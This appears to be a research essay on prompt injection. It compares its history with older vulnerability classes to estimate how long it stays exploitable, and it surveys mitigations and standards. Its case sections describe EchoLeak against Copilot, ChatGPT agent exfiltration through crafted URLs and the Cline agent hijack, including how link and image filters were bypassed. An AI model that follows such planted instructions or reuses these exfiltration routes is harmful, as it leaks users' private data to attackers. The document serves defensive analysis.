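There is less evidence that AI has already sped up exploitation than the headlines suggest. Verizon claimed in its press release that attackers were using AI to cut the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". But its breach data end in late 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted research, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Exploits also came quickly long before AI. Przymus and colleagues cite a study of 14,000 flaws published between 1996 and 2006, in which 95% of the exploits were available within a month of disclosure. In Verizon's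 data on malware written with AI help, criminals mostly used familiar techniques, and less than 2.5% of the cases involved techniques with at most one known example.

Even so, the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71. Better detection could account for part of the increase.

Faster exploit writing matters because defenders aren't patching faster. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is exposed for 13 days if attackers take 30 days to write an exploit, and for 42 days if attackers take one day.

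### What a provider can change for everyone

Fixes for prompt injection can reach users faster than fixes for most older classes, because the companies behind the leading models run them on their own servers. A provider that trains a more resistant model can give it to every customer at once, with nothing to install, which largely eliminates the 43-day delay. The same is true of finished products that a vendor hosts.

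EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows both the benefit and its limits. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described how an attacker could steal information from it by sending one email, which the employee did not have to open. The email read like ordinary advice to a colleague and never mentioned AI, so it passed Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information Copilot could see into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image.

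To block this last step, Copilot removed links to outside sites, and the page loaded images only from approved addresses. Aim's researchers got past the link removal by writing a link in an unusual way, and past the image restriction by using an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address for them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customer who had been harmed. But the fix closed only one route for data to leave Copilot. Copilot still has to read strangers' emails alongside private documents, because customers buy it to do that, and the model still receives both as one text.

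ChatGPT went through the same cycle twice. In 2025 the security company Radware showed that a planted email could make ChatGPT's research agent copy personal details into a web address and open it. OpenAI then stopped the agent from adding anything to an address it had been given. In January 2026 Radware described a way around this, in which the attacker's email supplied a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. OpenAI blocked this method too. Christey had seen the same pattern of narrow patches in young products.

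A provider also can't make the most important choices for its customers. A company that builds its own agent decides which inboxes and websites the agent reads, which tools it can use, and when a person has to approve an action.

| Change | Who has to act | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| More resistant hosted model | The provider | Customers who have fixed their software to an older version |
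| Correction to a hosted product | The vendor | Time to find and close the route |
| Correction to an agent-building toolkit | The toolkit's developers, then everyone who built on it | The same chain as in Maven |
| More resistant version of a downloadable model | Everyone who runs a copy | Nobody can update the copies centrally |
| Isolation or narrower permissions | Each company that deploys an agent | Redesign, and features that users lose |

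Central updates therefore spread mitigations quickly, since a better-trained model is still only a mitigation. Isolation, the nearest thing to a fix, spreads only as fast as individual companies adopt it. SQL injection had the same problem, because each website's own code had to be fixed. Vendors that host whole products are the exception. If Microsoft rebuilt Copilot so that a stranger's email could never influence an action, all its customers would get the safer design on the same day, and would lose any features the redesign removed.

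### How much criminals use it

Most of the known attacks, including those on Copilot and ChatGPT, came from researchers. OpenAI said in November 2025 that attackers had not widely adopted prompt injection, but security vendors have reported more activity since then. In early 2026, Palo Alto Networks described web pages that contained hidden instructions for AI systems, including an attempt to get a fraudulent advertisement past an automated reviewer. Hidden instructions show that someone attempted an attack, but not that it succeeded, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

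In February 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding tool, which installed another AI agent on users' computers about 4,000 times before Cline's developers withdrew it. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had described a weakness in how the developers sorted bug reports. They used an AI agent that could run commands, and anyone could submit a report. An instruction in a report's title could take over the agent and lead the attacker to the credentials for publishing new versions. The attacker appears to have used this route. A better model might not have followed the instruction, but the developers could have prevented the attack with any model by allowing the agent only to label reports.

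Criminals have had little need for prompt injection so far. They can still get in through unpatched software and stolen passwords, and they already know how to sell what they find. That probably explains the low number of attacks better than any strength in the defences, but it also means companies feel less pressure to make agents safer. David C credits a decade of breaches with bringing safer defaults to databases, and most companies that deploy agents have not yet suffered a breach that would make them accept a less capable design.

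## How long prompt injection may stay exploitable

The histories of four older vulnerability classes allow a rough estimate of how long prompt injection may stay exploitable. Each history can be divided into three intervals: the time until a fix was known, the time until the fix became the default, and the time until old systems were replaced. Adding similar intervals to September 2022, when prompt injection got its name, gives a range of years in which it might stop being exploitable. The four classes differ from one another and from prompt injection, so the estimate depends as much on the assumptions as on the dates.

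### The classes side by side

A question mark follows each date that rests on judgement.

| Class | First description | First working fix | First secure default | First measured decline | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 1972 | 2015? | 2019? (Android) | 2019–2022 (Android) | Below 20% of Android's flaws, still common elsewhere |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1997 | 2010? | Missing | Rare in websites, second on MITRE's list |
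| Cross-site scripting | 2003 or earlier | 2003? | 2013? (Google) | 2011–2013 (one Google application) | Nearly gone at Google, first on MITRE's list |
| Phishing for passwords | 1987 | 2017 or earlier | Missing | Missing | Phishing starts 16% of breaches |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2025? | Missing | Missing | Resistance varies widely between models |

The date for memory corruption is the first stable release of Rust, because older safe languages were unsuitable for operating systems and browsers. Nobody has published a series on how many websites had SQL injection flaws, so the 2010 date is when attacks peaked, according to David C. The 2017 date for phishing is the year Google began requiring security keys. The 2025 date for prompt injection is the year of CaMeL, which counts as a fix only for agents whose actions a program can decide in advance.

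Subtracting the dates gives the intervals.

| Class | Wait for a fix | Adoption as the default | Replacement of old systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 43 years | 4 years | 5 years for an 84% fall |
| SQL injection | None | 12 years | Up to 15 years |
| Cross-site scripting | None? | 10 years at Google | 2 years in one application |
| Phishing for passwords | Up to 30 years | Unfinished after 9 years | Not begun |
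| Prompt injection | 3 years | Not begun | Not begun |

Four years is a low estimate for memory corruption. It counts to about 2019, when Android began its switch, but most of Android's new code was in safe languages only from 2022, and counting to then would make the interval seven years. Some parts took longer still. Vander Stoep reported in late 2025 that Android had only just shipped its first production Rust driver, in version 6.12 of the Linux kernel. The intervals can also overlap, so adding them together somewhat overstates the total. The number of flaws in Android, for example, was already falling while its developers were still changing languages.

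### Two meanings of "exploitable"

In the strict sense, a class is exploitable if an attacker can succeed at all, whatever the cost. In the economic sense, it is exploitable if success is worth more than it costs. An attack pays when

p × v > c

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, v is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of one attempt. Dividing c by v gives the success rate below which the attacker loses money. The table assumes, for illustration, that each attempt costs five cents.

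| Value of one success | The attack stops paying below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| $5,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in 1,000,000 |

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, which would be too high for any row of the table. The comparison is crude, because writing a good attack costs more than sending it, and a criminal also has to turn a hijacked agent into money. But it shows why limiting an agent's powers helps even when the model stays the same. An agent that can lose at most $50 is a poor target if no more than 0.1% of attempts succeed. If it can send $50,000, roughly the median loss in an American business email scam, the rate has to be a thousand times lower.

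OpenAI has the economic sense in mind for its Atlas browser agent. It wrote in December 2025 that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and that it aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI also asks users to reduce what a successful attack is worth, for example by leaving the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and not telling it to review their email and take "whatever action is needed".

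### If safe designs become the default

Suppose the makers of the main agent platforms make isolation the default within a few years. The fix dates from 2025, and Android's four years of adoption would take prompt injection to 2029. The time to replace old systems then decides the result:

- 2029 + 2 years, from the Google web application, gives 2031.
- 2029 + 5 years, from Android, gives 2034.
- 2029 + 15 years, from SQL injection in ordinary websites, gives 2044.

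The range is therefore 2031 to 2044. "Exploitable" here has nearly its strict meaning, because isolation would leave attackers only the data that a permitted action uses.

The early end of the range fits products that a vendor hosts and can redesign centrally, while the late end fits agents that companies built for themselves and then neglected. Fifteen years is probably too long an estimate for most of these agents. Agent software is only a few years old, and companies have to revisit it whenever a provider retires a model, whereas a website from 2009 could run untouched for a decade.

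There is more reason to doubt the four years of adoption. For Android, Rust was safer and, by Google's figures, also quicker to work with. Isolation improves safety but removes features, so a platform that makes it the default may lose customers to one that doesn't. The scenario also leaves out agents that have to take instructions from what they read, so the estimate for those has to come from one of the other two scenarios.

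### If models become very resistant but not immune

In this scenario, training keeps lowering the success rate of prompt injection but never brings it to zero. Strictly speaking, prompt injection then remains exploitable for as long as people use such models to read text from strangers.

Windows gives an estimate for the economic sense, because memory flaws there became much less useful to attackers while remaining just as common. Microsoft shipped stack canaries in 2002 and address randomisation in 2007. The share of serious flaws that attackers were known to exploit within 30 days of a patch fell from 28% in 2010 to 4% in 2015. Reaching 4% therefore took 13 years from canaries, eight from randomisation, or five from the 2010 figure.

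The starting date for prompt injection could be December 2025, when OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against its own automated attacker. Training against injection began earlier, so choosing this date is another judgement. Adding the three intervals to December 2025 suggests that prompt injection may stay exploitable until 2030, 2033 or 2038.

Fixes for prompt injection can spread faster than fixes for Windows did, because a provider can update a hosted model for everyone overnight, while Microsoft had to wait for people to buy new versions of Windows. However, injections are easier to write than memory exploits, which take rare skill. An injection is ordinary writing that a language model can draft and revise. Cheap automated attempts would keep the attack profitable at success rates that would have discouraged someone writing Windows exploits by hand. The two effects are hard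 to compare, but 2030 looks optimistic.

Even at the end of this range, targets of espionage would still be at risk, because a spy who wants one official's correspondence will spend far more per successful attack than a thief who would accept any working bank account.

### If neither happens

If isolation remains a specialist choice and models remain easy to hijack, the best guide is the full course of an earlier vulnerability class. SQL injection took 27 years to go from its first description to being rare in websites (1998 to 2025). Counting from 2022, the same span would take prompt injection to 2049. Memory corruption took 52 years from the US Air Force study to the 84% fall in Android, which would give 2074. Counting from the Morris worm of 1988 is arguably fairer, because prompt injection was public knowledge within days, and it gives 36 years and an end in 2058.

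Phishing is 39 years old and still continues, so it gives no end date. Prompt injection may therefore stay exploitable until sometime between 2049 and 2074, or indefinitely. The two senses of "exploitable" are equivalent here, because attacks that often succeed also require few resources.

The far end deserves little weight because software in 2049 may not use today's kind of language model. Separate channels for a model's instructions and data, which Willison hoped for in 2022, would be a fix in the strict sense, and prompt injection would then follow the safe-default scenario.

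| | Safe designs become the default | Models become very resistant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success possible | Until 2031–2044, where isolation fits the task | No end date | Until 2049–2074, or no end date |
| Success at a cost attackers will pay | The same years, or sooner | Until 2030–2038 | The same years |
| Classes that supplied the numbers | Memory corruption, cross-site scripting, SQL injection | Memory corruption | SQL injection, memory corruption, phishing |

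### The assumption that matters most

The table takes the middle estimate of the safe-default scenario, 2034, and changes one interval at a time.

| Change | Interval | New result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems go as fast as in one Google application | 5 years becomes 2 | 2031 | 3 years earlier |
| Adoption is as slow as for SQL injection | 4 years becomes 12 | 2042 | 8 years later |
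| Old systems last as long as websites with SQL injection | 5 years becomes 15 | 2044 | 10 years later |
| Isolation is not the fix, and one takes as long as for memory corruption | 3 years becomes 43 | 2074 | 40 years later |

Whether isolation counts as the fix therefore affects the estimate several times more than anything about adoption, and the answer depends on the task. An agent that sorts invoices has had a fix since 2025, but a general assistant that acts on its user's email still has none. The estimate differs by kind of agent, so a single date for the end of prompt injection would hide its most useful part.

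### Classes that nearly vanished

Memory corruption, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and phishing are familiar partly because they lasted, so predictions based only on them will make any new class look durable. Format-string flaws are the obvious example of a class that did not last as long.

In C, the function `printf` displays text according to a format string, in which a marker such as `%s` means "insert a piece of text here". A careless programmer writes `printf(name)` to display a visitor's name. If the visitor types markers instead of a name, `printf` reads whatever is in memory where the missing values should be, and the marker `%n` makes it write to memory. Writing `printf("%s", name)` fixes this because `printf` then treats whatever the visitor typed as text.

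Format string flaws became widely known around 2000. In 2004, the method above would have predicted that they would end in 2027 based on the record of SQL injection, or in 2052 based on that of memory corruption. Instead, their share of all published flaws fell from 3.2% in 2001 to 0.9% in 2006, according to MITRE. GCVE's *Use of Externally-Controlled Format String* lists 556 flaws in total. Even if all of them had appeared in a single year, they would be only about 1.4% of the 39,080 records behind MITRE's 2025 ranking. These flaws are rare but still appear. In October 2026, vuln.today's *CWE 134* recorded one in ASUS routers that lets an attacker who has logged in as an administrator run commands.

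Defenders had two advantages against format string flaws that they lacked against SQL injection. MITRE noted that researchers could find calls to functions such as `printf` in source code by crude methods, so a simple search turns up most possible flaws. The flaw also rarely lets an attacker run code in languages other than C, which kept it out of most web applications.

PHP remote file inclusion may have declined even faster. In this attack, a web application written in PHP loads and runs a program file from an address the attacker supplies. MITRE counted 96 such flaws in 2005 and 913 in 2006, when it noted that proper configuration was often enough to remove the danger. In Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones*, MITRE's Christey said many web hosting firms still left on the older setting that allowed many of these attacks. In late 2006 PHP's developers released a version that refused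 by default to include files from remote addresses. A wider category, malicious file execution, was third on OWASP's 2007 list and absent in 2010, according to The Record's comparison of the editions.

The departure from the list overstates the decline, because OWASP began ranking by risk in 2010. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in, shows that a vulnerability can leave the list and still be a serious problem. It was fifth on OWASP's list in 2007 and 2010 and gone by 2017, yet it came third in MITRE's 2025 ranking.

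Numeric errors, such as integer overflows, may also seem to have nearly disappeared mostly because cataloguers now classify them differently. *Characterizing Vulnerabilities in a Major Linux Distribution* (Tate, Bollinadi and Moore, 2020) covers 3,232 flaws that the makers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, fixed in the first year of each of four releases. Numeric errors fell from 7.0% of these flaws in the 2012 release to 0.2% in the 2018 one, while out-of-bounds memory access remained the most common type, at 24% to 39%. Tate and colleagues warn that cataloguers may now classify an integer overflow that leads to an out-of-bounds access as an out-of-bounds access. Microsoft's engineers were still reporting hundreds of integer overflows in 2023, so reclassification is the likelier explanation.

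A fairer test would start with a list drawn up before anyone knew which classes would last. MITRE's figures allow such a test, and the ten most common types of 2001 include several that few people discuss now.

| Type | Flaws in 2001 | Flaws in 2006 | Share in 2001 | Share in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 279 | 541 | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Directory traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 127 | 315 | 8.9% | 4.5% |
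| Symbolic links (tricking a program into following a link to another file) | 64 | 31 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Operating-system command injection | 55 | 29 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Format strings | 46 | 62 | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| All published flaws | 1,432 | 6,944 | | |

Nine of the ten types lost share in those five years, but only two of them, symbolic links and command injection, had fewer flaws in 2006 than in 2001. MITRE covered its sources more thoroughly in 2006, which raises the later counts. It could not tell whether those two types declined because software had improved or because researchers had stopped looking for them. The decline in command injection did not last, and in 2025 command injection had more entries in KEV than any other weakness in MITRE's top 25.

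Most of the ten classes thus persisted, even though the list was not chosen to show persistence. Format strings are the only one with good evidence here of having become rare. The vanished classes still make the early end of the estimate earlier. If a platform switched isolation on as quickly as PHP's developers changed their setting, adoption would take about a year instead of four. That year has already passed for prompt injection without a new default, so the earliest realistic date for the switch is 2027. Adding the two years from the Google application puts the start of the safe-default range at 2029 instead of 2031, and the end stays at 2044.

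They don't change the other two scenarios, which assume that no such switch occurs, but they do suggest when one could. Format strings and remote file inclusion faded because the fix was easy and removed almost no features, and because one search or one setting reached most of the affected code. A change to agent platforms could also reach much of the affected code, as it did with PHP, since a few platforms serve many developers. But isolation isn't as easy to apply without losing features.

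### What forecasters expect

Few published forecasts give a date. Among commercial forecasts, the closest is from Gartner, a research firm that sells companies advice on technology, including AI security. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit access control weaknesses and prompt injection. An invitation to one of its briefings, *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), describes prompt injection as a "primary attack vector" in those attacks. Gartner also expects spending on securing AI to grow from $4.8 billion in 2027 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The attack forecast covers the share of successful attacks, not their number, and doesn't separate prompt injection from access control weaknesses. It fits all three scenarios, because prompt injection doesn't disappear before 2029 in any of them.

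Practitioners say the problem will last for years but not how many, so their predictions are too vague to test. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection "for years to come". Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that AI systems will keep behaving unpredictably "for years to come". He compares defending an agent with managing employees who might be manipulated or confused, which puts him among those who expect a permanent risk.

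The only numerical forecast of an end to prompt injection comes from a very small prediction market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, on when a leading model whose weights anyone can download will reliably withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The market uses the economic sense of security, not the strict one, so the model need not be perfect. The question's author gives Linux and Chrome as examples of software that reliably withstands attack today. To qualify, a model must have been out for a while, with no research papers showing how to break it and agreement that breaking it is hard.

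| By 1 January | Chance the market gave |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

These prices appear to date from before 2026. On Gray Swan's tracker, attackers nearly always succeeded against Nvidia's downloadable model within 15 attempts, so the market's even chance by January 2027 looks far too high. The market might still be right about 2030, the early end of the range for very resistant models, but a handful of small bets is weak evidence either way.

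### A standard for a risk that will last

Organisations that deploy agents now have to plan for a risk with no agreed end. David C aligned his advice with TS 104 223, a technical specification that the European standards body ETSI published in April 2025. On 8 December 2025, the day David C's post appeared, ETSI adopted the specification's successor, the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Wired-Gov reports that the British government also plans to update its code of practice on AI security to match.

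The standard tells organisations to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after they have applied their controls. It sets duties for the developer, which makes or adapts the model or system, and the operator, which deploys it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Situation | What the standard asks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't resolve a threat | The developer tells the operator, and the operator tells the users | Shall |
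| The developer can't supply an update | The developer has a contingency plan | Shall |
| The system connects to other systems or data | It gets only the permissions its job needs, after a risk assessment | Shall |
| Something goes wrong | The operator has logs and a recovery plan for attacks on AI | Shall |
| The operator monitors the remaining risk | It reviews its systems according to its appetite for risk | Should |

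A company might give its staff an email assistant built on someone else's model. The model's developer can't remove prompt injection, so it has to tell the company about the risk, and the company has to warn its staff. The company also has to justify each permission the assistant gets. An assistant that only summarises messages doesn't need permission to send them. Careful employers treat payment fraud in a similar way.

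The standard has gaps. It mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but the attacks it lists for threat analysis are data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data) and two ways of extracting information about that data. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. It also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody can do that for prompt injection in the strict sense, so an assessor would have to read the requirement in the economic sense, but the standard doesn't specify how costly an attack has to be.
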